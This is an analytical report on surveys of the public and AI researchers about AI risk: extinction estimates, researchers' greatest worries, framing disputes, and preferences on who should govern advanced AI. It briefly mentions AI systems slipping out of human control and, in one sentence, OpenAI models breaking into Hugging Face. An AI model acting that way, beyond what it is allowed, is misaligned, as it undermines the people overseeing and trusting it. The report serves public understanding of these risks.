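AI ranks much higher when people are asked about their fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey published that same October. Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money in the future. Yet living costs dominated their political priorities. People can fear a possible harm more than their current bills and still want politicians to deal with the bills first.

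Jain expects AI to matter far more to voters once its harms reach them, and compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. Data centres may be an early example of this pattern, since they are a visible local downside of AI. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72 percent of people opposed having one in their community.

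### What do people picture when they hear "AI"?

Even questions unrelated to extinction can give opposite impressions of public opinion. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Americans were mainly concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were mainly excited. In an Ipsos survey the same year, 42 percent of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 41 percent disagreed.

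Pew's wording prompts people to think about what AI will lead to, while Ipsos' prompts them to think about products, many of which they use because they find them helpful. Someone who relies on a translation app but fears for translators' jobs could, without contradiction, agree with the Ipsos statement and tell Pew that they are mainly concerned.

In October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had thought of tools like ChatGPT. Others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had thought of futuristic systems unlike anything they had used.

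Whether people had considered AI's effects on society made an even bigger difference. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent of the sample who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

This doesn't prove that thinking about society turns people against AI. Respondents gave their reasons after answering, and those who already disliked AI may have cited social harms to justify their answer. Second Raven also didn't closely reproduce the Ipsos result, since 50 percent of its sample agreed overall and only 20 percent disagreed. Differences in the sample or the answer options must account for some of that gap.

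This problem affects polls about extinction even more. Whether people find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd may depend on whether they picture a chatbot that helps with homework or an army of autonomous weapons.

### Blue Rose and its critics

Blue Rose got very different results when it asked about optimism in two ways. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Mentioning society may have made people gloomier, as Second Raven's interviews would suggest. Some people may also have taken "future development" to mean technical progress, which they could expect without welcoming it.

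*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), attacks the survey as a campaign tool for the Democratic Party and calls the Blue Rose report "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda". ITIF is a think tank with a strong position of its own, arguing that technology raises living standards by making the economy more productive.

ITIF is right that some of the questions are loaded. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, or giving those companies incentives to beat foreign rivals, even if they could "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose the workers and 20 percent the companies. Someone who thinks AI will raise wages, or who wants both innovation and help for workers, has no good answer.

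ITIF is also right about the purpose of Blue Rose's report, which ends with experiments measuring how much each of more than a thousand videos increased support for Democrats. One example script includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF sees no credible basis for that figure.

ITIF's complaint that Blue Rose primed people by telling them the economy is rigged before measuring their views is weaker. Blue Rose offered "rigged for the elite" as one of two opposing answers; the other was that things are mostly fair. Blue Rose also dates that question to December 2025, whereas the questions about AI come from surveys in January and March 2026. The talk of using AI to "stack the deck" is from the firm's commentary on the results.

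ITIF selects its evidence too. It says the nearly even split of 44 to 41 percent reflects "actual public sentiment", but doesn't mention that pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one when Blue Rose asked about society. It also objects to the prominence of another finding, that 69 percent of people think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, because it regards such AI as science fiction. But frontier developers are working towards superintelligence, so it is reasonable to ask people what they think of it, even though a hypothetical question is a poor guide to how they feel about today's chatbots.

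Slanted wording doesn't always change the result. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question contained no arguments, 61 percent when it included the technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed an effect of several points. The version with only the leaders' fears had drawn 69 percent support in the larger poll earlier that month, which suggests that timing or the surrounding questions mattered more than the arguments.

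### Who changed their minds at Harvard?

Hearing an hour of argument about extinction should move people who have thought little about it more than people who know the subject well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small study that fits this expectation. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

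About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They were not typical of the public, or even of Harvard students. About half worked outside academia, 15 percent were retired, and only four were undergraduates. Nearly half had heard or read a great deal about the arguments beforehand or considered themselves experts, and only one had heard nothing about them.

The survey's respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but this overstates the change, because 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

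| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. Before the event, estimates did not clearly differ by familiarity, so newcomers weren't just catching up with better-informed members of the audience. The result for experts means little because it is based on two people.

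The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room where the speaker clearly hoped for a high number. It also had no follow-up, so participants may have returned to their old views within a week. People willing to spend an evening on a book with that title were probably unusually open to its message. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which is another reason for someone else to replicate it.

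### Settled opinions or answers on the spot?

Most people probably form their answers about extinction only when a pollster asks. If they had settled expectations, they would answer similar questions similarly and would not so often call incompatible futures likely. More of them would also treat AI as a political priority. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 40 percent said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all.

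Steady poll figures for concern are only weak evidence that individuals' answers are firm, because a stable total can hide unstable answers. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, every poll would find about half the public concerned. A better test would be to ask the same people the extinction question months apart, as Annenberg did with its question about AI's impact on the country. Answers to that question were fairly consistent, which suggests that people's general outlook on AI is more than a passing mood.

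It seems likely that many Americans have a lasting unease about AI but work out what it means for human survival only when someone asks. The size of the worried group is therefore hard to measure, and a major accident or a persuasive campaign could change it quickly. Some people do hold firm views. At Harvard, three quarters of those who already knew a great deal about the arguments did not change their estimate.

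## Do AI researchers and the public see the same risks?

AI researchers and the public fear many of the same harms, but researchers expect far greater benefits from AI. In one team's survey, few researchers named human extinction as their greatest worry. When another team asked researchers for probabilities, the typical answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something about as bad. The two teams disagree about which kind of question better measures researchers' views.

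### The University College London survey

The largest survey of AI researchers so far is probably the one from University College London (UCL), reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 43,325 papers that researchers had posted to an online archive since January 2020 and invited 99,516 of their authors, picked at random, to take part. The questionnaire was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team received 5,318 completed responses and analysed 4,260.

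Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, 71 percent had a PhD and 81 percent were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent), although the questionnaire was only in English.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public by reusing questions from 2023 British surveys. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the UK public. The researchers' figure combines 54 percent who saw more benefits and 33 percent who saw an even balance (Tech Brew, 2025). Nine percent of researchers and 28 percent of the public thought the risks were greater. About 15 percent of the public gave none of these answers. Excluding people in both groups who gave none of them, the figures are 91 and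 67 percent, so indecision explains about a fifth of the gap.

AI researchers and the public were furthest apart on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Thirty-six percent of the public did not think it could, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers.

When asked to pick harms from a list, the public and AI researchers both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Their rankings first differed at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put reduced social interaction. These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later, though researchers in Britain answered much like the rest.

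Among people with an opinion, academic researchers and the British public were also about equally likely to want companies to get explicit permission from creators before using their work to train models. Overall, 47 percent of researchers and 37 percent of the public wanted this, but a quarter of the public didn't know, compared with 5 percent of researchers. Without the undecided, both figures are about 49 percent.

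### The gap is in the benefits

Pew found a similar pattern in the United States in 2024, when it surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts who had written or presented work for AI conferences. The table shows the percentage who expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years, as Stanford HAI reports it.

| Area | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
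| The economy | 69 | 21 |
| School education | 61 | 24 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 |
| Personal relationships | 22 | 7 |
| News | 18 | 10 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 |

Some of the experts' optimism may come from knowledge and some from self-interest, since most of them have careers in AI. Pew's figures can't separate the two. Experts weren't optimistic about everything, though, and expected almost as little good for elections as the public did. On employment, 39 percent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent of the public.

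A single question about whether risks outweigh benefits hides people who see a lot of both. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked for them in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the result:

| Segment | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
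| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, about half of the scientists and almost half of the public see high risks. The two groups again differ on the benefits, which 62 percent of scientists and 26 percent of the public rate highly.

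This overlap in fears predates ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compared 524 machine-learning researchers, surveyed in 2019, with 2,000 American adults. Both groups placed data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important issues to manage. The public cared more than the researchers about keeping AI systems aligned with human values, which is now a central concern of AI safety research.

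### One greatest worry

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let researchers answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three, and found that no single worry dominated.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
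| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Americans seem to rank the dangers in a similar order. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment were five separate categories that together account for up to 12 percent of answers, more than malicious use alone. But merging related categories would also raise the share for misuse, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. With or without merging, more answers concerned how people use AI than what AI might do by itself.

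In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, makes a similar point about the 3.4 percent, noting that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI and that few respondents explained what misuse they had in mind. A researcher who wrote "bad actors" could have meant spammers or people who engineer a virus that kills millions.

Researchers' worries also vary with how far they expect AI to advance. Fifty-one percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Ten percent of those who did not think AGI was inevitable named hype, compared with 2 percent of those who did.

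### A 5 percent chance of disaster

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks researchers for forecasts instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024 preprint) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

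| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Many researchers put the chance near zero and nearly half put it at 10 percent or more, so "researchers think the chance is 5 percent" is a poor summary.

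The 10 percent median for losing control of AI is inconsistent with the lower median for disaster from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could bring disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same pattern appeared in 2022, and the samples were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. YouGov found the public making this mistake about nuclear war, and AI researchers evidently make it too when a question names a vivid cause.

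All respondents also assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5 percent chance.

### How both answers can be sincere

Suppose a researcher thinks AI-made videos are 90 percent likely to distort an election in her country within five years, and that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity one day. She can truthfully answer "fake videos" when UCL asks for her greatest worry, because she expects to see that damage herself, and "5 percent" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction. If every researcher agreed with her, the UCL team would find that nobody named existential risk as their greatest worry, while AI Impacts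 would report a median of 5 percent.

Her 5 percent estimate of the chance of extinction could still matter more for policy than her greatest worry, because with about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Few people calculate this when asked what worries them, and some would reject it as a guide to what they should worry about.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion, with 79 percent. Ranked by extreme concern alone, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. Respondents to the same survey therefore gave extinction a sizeable probability but ranked misinformation above it. The UCL survey asked different questions,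 which explains most of the apparent conflict between the two.

### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey's framing undermines its findings. They say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers who had supported campaigns on existential risk. It also quotes the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who called "vague, hyped-up notions" a smokescreen for more urgent problems.

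Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says money for this work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. The team spent much of the money on paying respondents $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

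Grace also claims that the AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate than UCL's, 15 percent to 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the UCL survey because they count everyone who started it, while the 4 percent figure counts only the responses the team analysed. The fairest comparison is the share of invited people who finished, about 5 percent for UCL and 14 percent for AI Impacts. AI Impacts still has the higher rate, but most people invited to either survey did not answer.

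Her best evidence against bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result can't be due to people who were already very worried being keener to take part. But if these respondents had hardly considered the subject, many of them probably made up a number on the spot, as members of the public seem to do when pollsters ask about extinction.

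Another objection is that people who answer 5 percent may just mean "small". The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked people for their odds of extinction in two formats. One group gave a percentage. Another first read examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the second format lowered the estimates by a factor of 750,000. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into 1 in 15 million.

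Grace answers that someone who believed the risk was that small would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that nobody has yet replicated the result. She adds that researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. That suggests the estimates would not fall sharply if people thought about them more, though people who take the danger seriously are also more likely to think about it.

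Grace concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable. Her respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to machines being able to do every job until 2116. These dates should be close together, since a job is a bundle of tasks. In a separate forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave a median 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. The experts know more about AI, but superforecasters may be better at turning knowledge into probabilities.

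Grace's best argument for asking anyway is that people used to say nobody who works on AI fears extinction, and the surveys have shown that some do. That holds even if the true risk is nowhere near 5 percent. UCL's question is better suited to showing what researchers think about most, and wasn't designed to find out how many of them consider extinction possible.

### Newer panels of experts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel, known as LEAP, which compares experts with superforecasters and the public. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. In its *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest worked in industry, economics or policy think tanks.

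In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

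| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures help explain why experts disagree so much about risk. Two people could agree on how dangerous each scenario would be and still give very different overall estimates because only one expects rapid progress. The figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, whose question included a permanent loss of human power, even if nobody died.

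Experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35 percent. Experts also tend to expect faster change. According to Stanford HAI, they predicted that AI would assist with about 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10 percent. Experts expect a more powerful technology, with both larger benefits and a greater chance of serious accidents, so it is too simple to describe them as calm and the public as alarmed.

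A panel of people who work on AI risk gave even higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks to have more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see each other's reasoning and revise their ratings (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). If all 24 risks had exactly a 5 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. Either the risks overlap a great deal, or some experts use 5 percent to mean "not negligible", as critics suspect the AI Impacts respondents did.

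### The certainty trough

People who build a technology are often less sure about it than people who only promote or use it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough in a study of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who had worked on the systems knew how much judgement went into the tests. Officials one step away saw only the results and were confident in them, while outsiders who opposed the project also had doubts. Doubt therefore starts high, dips and rises again as distance from the technology increases.

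O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support this idea for AI, because researchers hold more varied views than the few prominent voices who dominate the debate. But researchers can disagree without any of them being unsure, as they would if half were certain of disaster and half were certain of success. Grace and colleagues offer better evidence that individual researchers are unsure, since 64 percent of those surveyed gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. None of these surveys separately measured the views of the people who should be most confident according to this idea, such as investors and company executives, so the dip itself remains untested.

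It is also hard to say who is closest to AI. A professor may know how language models work without having seen the newest ones inside a frontier developer. Someone can also know the technology well without having studied its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. People close to AI do not always doubt the risk, either. The same study cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero.

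### What answers from 2023 and 2024 cannot show

O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but their respondents answered in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew points out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It was also two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The AI Impacts answers are even older, so none of these results can show what researchers think in late 2026.

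Researchers' views of AI risk may have changed less than events would suggest. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and researchers moved up by 13 years their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task. Yet the average answer to the first extinction question rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. Researchers can evidently revise how soon they expect powerful AI without revising their estimate of the danger.

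Researchers' views on the speed of development seem to have shifted more. In 2023, 35 percent of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The questions differed, so the rise in support for slowing down may be smaller than it looks.

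*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company staff, eventually drew 1,386 signatures. One signatory wrote that AI was progressing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". An open letter can't show what most employees think, but UCL's survey included relatively few company staff, since 77 percent of its respondents were in universities and research organisations.

### What researchers think of the public

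Many researchers believe that the public worries about AI because it doesn't understand it. Social scientists have long criticised the deficit model, of which this is a version. The model assumes that concern about a technology comes from ignorance and that information will cure it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent said people's concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In the UCL survey, more researchers named public misunderstanding as their greatest worry than existential risk. Researchers in companies were the most likely to think the public worries too much.

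Comparisons between the two groups give this belief only limited support. The public does know less about AI, which may explain why a third of British adults could see no good in it. But ignorance can't easily explain why the public and the researchers chose the same three harms. Learning what researchers expect would presumably make the public more worried about a serious accident, since the public's estimate of the chance of one is little more than half the researchers' estimate.

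How researchers see the public affects what role they would give it. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in decisions about how people use a system once it exists rather than in setting the aims of research or choosing which systems to build. A company that followed this preference might ask parents how schools should use its next model, but it wouldn't ask them whether to train it.

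This fits researchers' tendency to attribute the danger to misuse, because if users cause the harm, the public's role is to use AI well. But researchers don't hold users solely responsible. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Few seem to have seen public involvement as a remedy for the industry's influence. Only about 0.1 percent of the 3,718 answers about researchers' greatest worry mentioned the lack of public involvement in decisions about AI.

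## Who does the public want in charge of advanced AI?

Most Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI, but they disagree about who should do it. Independent experts tend to come first when pollsters offer them as an option, and AI companies usually rank low. The ranking changes with the list of options. Many people who want the government to regulate AI also doubt that it will do it well.

### RAND and "none of the above"

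The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent rated it 10.

RAND then asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

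Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is plausible, because RAND offered no "don't know" option. But the question was about trust, so people who distrusted everyone on the list, or who thought nobody should build such systems, would have given the same answer.

RAND's data contain some evidence that people chose "none of the above" out of indifference, and some that they chose it out of distrust. RAND estimated how the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" varied with people's other answers. Each extra point that people gave to the importance of US leadership in AI went with 18 to 31 percent higher odds of choosing each of the other options. That fits the idea that many "none" answers came from people with little interest in the subject. Each extra point for the importance of oversight went with 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational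 partnership over "none of the above", but 9 percent lower odds of choosing private firms. The result for private firms looks more like distrust than indifference.

RAND asked who should run AI systems, but the article treats the answers as preferences about oversight. These can differ, since someone might want a company to operate a model and the government to inspect it, as happens with airlines.

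Sargent and colleagues were struck that people favoured partnerships but also wanted their own country to win. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covers the same survey, reports that 72 percent rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more. But a public-private partnership can be entirely American, so grouping it with multinational partnerships shows little about support for international rule. The wish to lead may also be milder than RAND's figure suggests. When Pew Research Center offered answers in words instead of numbers, about four in ten Americans called US leadership extremely or very important, and 22 percent called it not too or not at all important.

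### Seven countries choose between rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, which made it possible to measure how much each feature affected people's choices. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

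They report the results as marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose. Suppose people see 100 proposals that aim at safety and 100 that aim at innovation, and choose 56 of the first and 44 of the second. The marginal means are then 56 and 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. If people didn't care about the aim, both would be about 50 percent. Because the other features vary at random, the gap can't come from, for example, safety proposals being international more often.

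The gap between safety and innovation was 12 points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were each about 3 points.

The gaps make people's preferences look weaker than they were, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If *x* is the percentage who chose safety when the aims differed, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *x* = 56, and *x* is about 60. The same calculation gives only about 53 percent for governments over firms and about 53 percent for international over national rules. People leaned clearly towards safety but were almost evenly split on who should write the rules.

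The averages also hide differences between countries:

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
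| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). The supplementary material suggests that India's result also just missed significance. Both results became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg counted every respondent equally instead of weighting the answers.

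China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries surveyed where the public did not prefer international rules. An international agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without these two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position.

They also suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules written by firms because people turn to private bodies when their state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. This explanation fits South Africa badly, because Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* lists it among the countries where about two thirds or more of people trust their nation to regulate AI. In India the figure was 89 percent, yet Indians in the experiment had no clear preference for government over firms.

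Views also depended on how AI would be used. People across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace. They favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for the other two uses.

Lundgren and Tallberg used opt-in panels, and about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. It told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably weakened the measured preferences more than it produced them. In India, South Africa and Britain, few people with little schooling took part, and some of them were weighted at least 16 times as heavily as the average respondent, which makes the results for those countries less precise. Every proposal in the experiment came from either a government or a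 technology firm, and none came from independent experts.

### The Future of Life Institute asks about superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in September and October 2025. It covers "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled specialists, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds them. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop each kind. Technology companies came fourth for both kinds, but first among the 15 percent of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

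Sixty-four percent of respondents rejected building superhuman AI under current conditions, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. They included 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

The institute released the results alongside its call for a ban, and its summary goes further than the data in two places. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) claims that only 5 percent support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but that figure counts only respondents who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. About another 11 percent wanted superhuman AI to go through normal business processes,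 which describes the status quo at least as well. The summary also says the condition for development is "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe. Bryson Gillette mentions only confirmation and doesn't specify who would confirm it, so a respondent could have had a company's own engineers in mind.

Most people had probably given superhuman AI little thought, so the description they read first may have shaped their answers. It described AI that can "outmaneuver human organizations" and design better versions of itself, and added that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. It ended more evenly, noting that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". The description is a fair account of what the institute wants to ban, but the 64 percent figure measures reactions to it and may not reflect opinions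 people already held.

Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood the questions. When asked to rate reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason and 23 percent called it a bad one, an answer few of them can have intended.

### Support for a pause and for almost everything else

Bryson Gillette also asked whether people supported or opposed several approaches to developing advanced AI. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. But at least as many supported regulating AI like software, which faces far fewer checks than medicines do, so at least 28 percent must have supported both this and the pause.

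Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, would produce this pattern. It would also help explain why 39 percent of the people who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was their most popular option. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation. Some of the overlap may be reasonable, because someone who wants a pause might accept light regulation as better than none. The survey can't show which approach people would choose if they could have only one.

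Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a similar result from August 2025, when 67 percent supported a pause and 16 percent opposed it. That poll also asked people to support or oppose a single idea, so people's tendency to agree could have inflated support in both polls.

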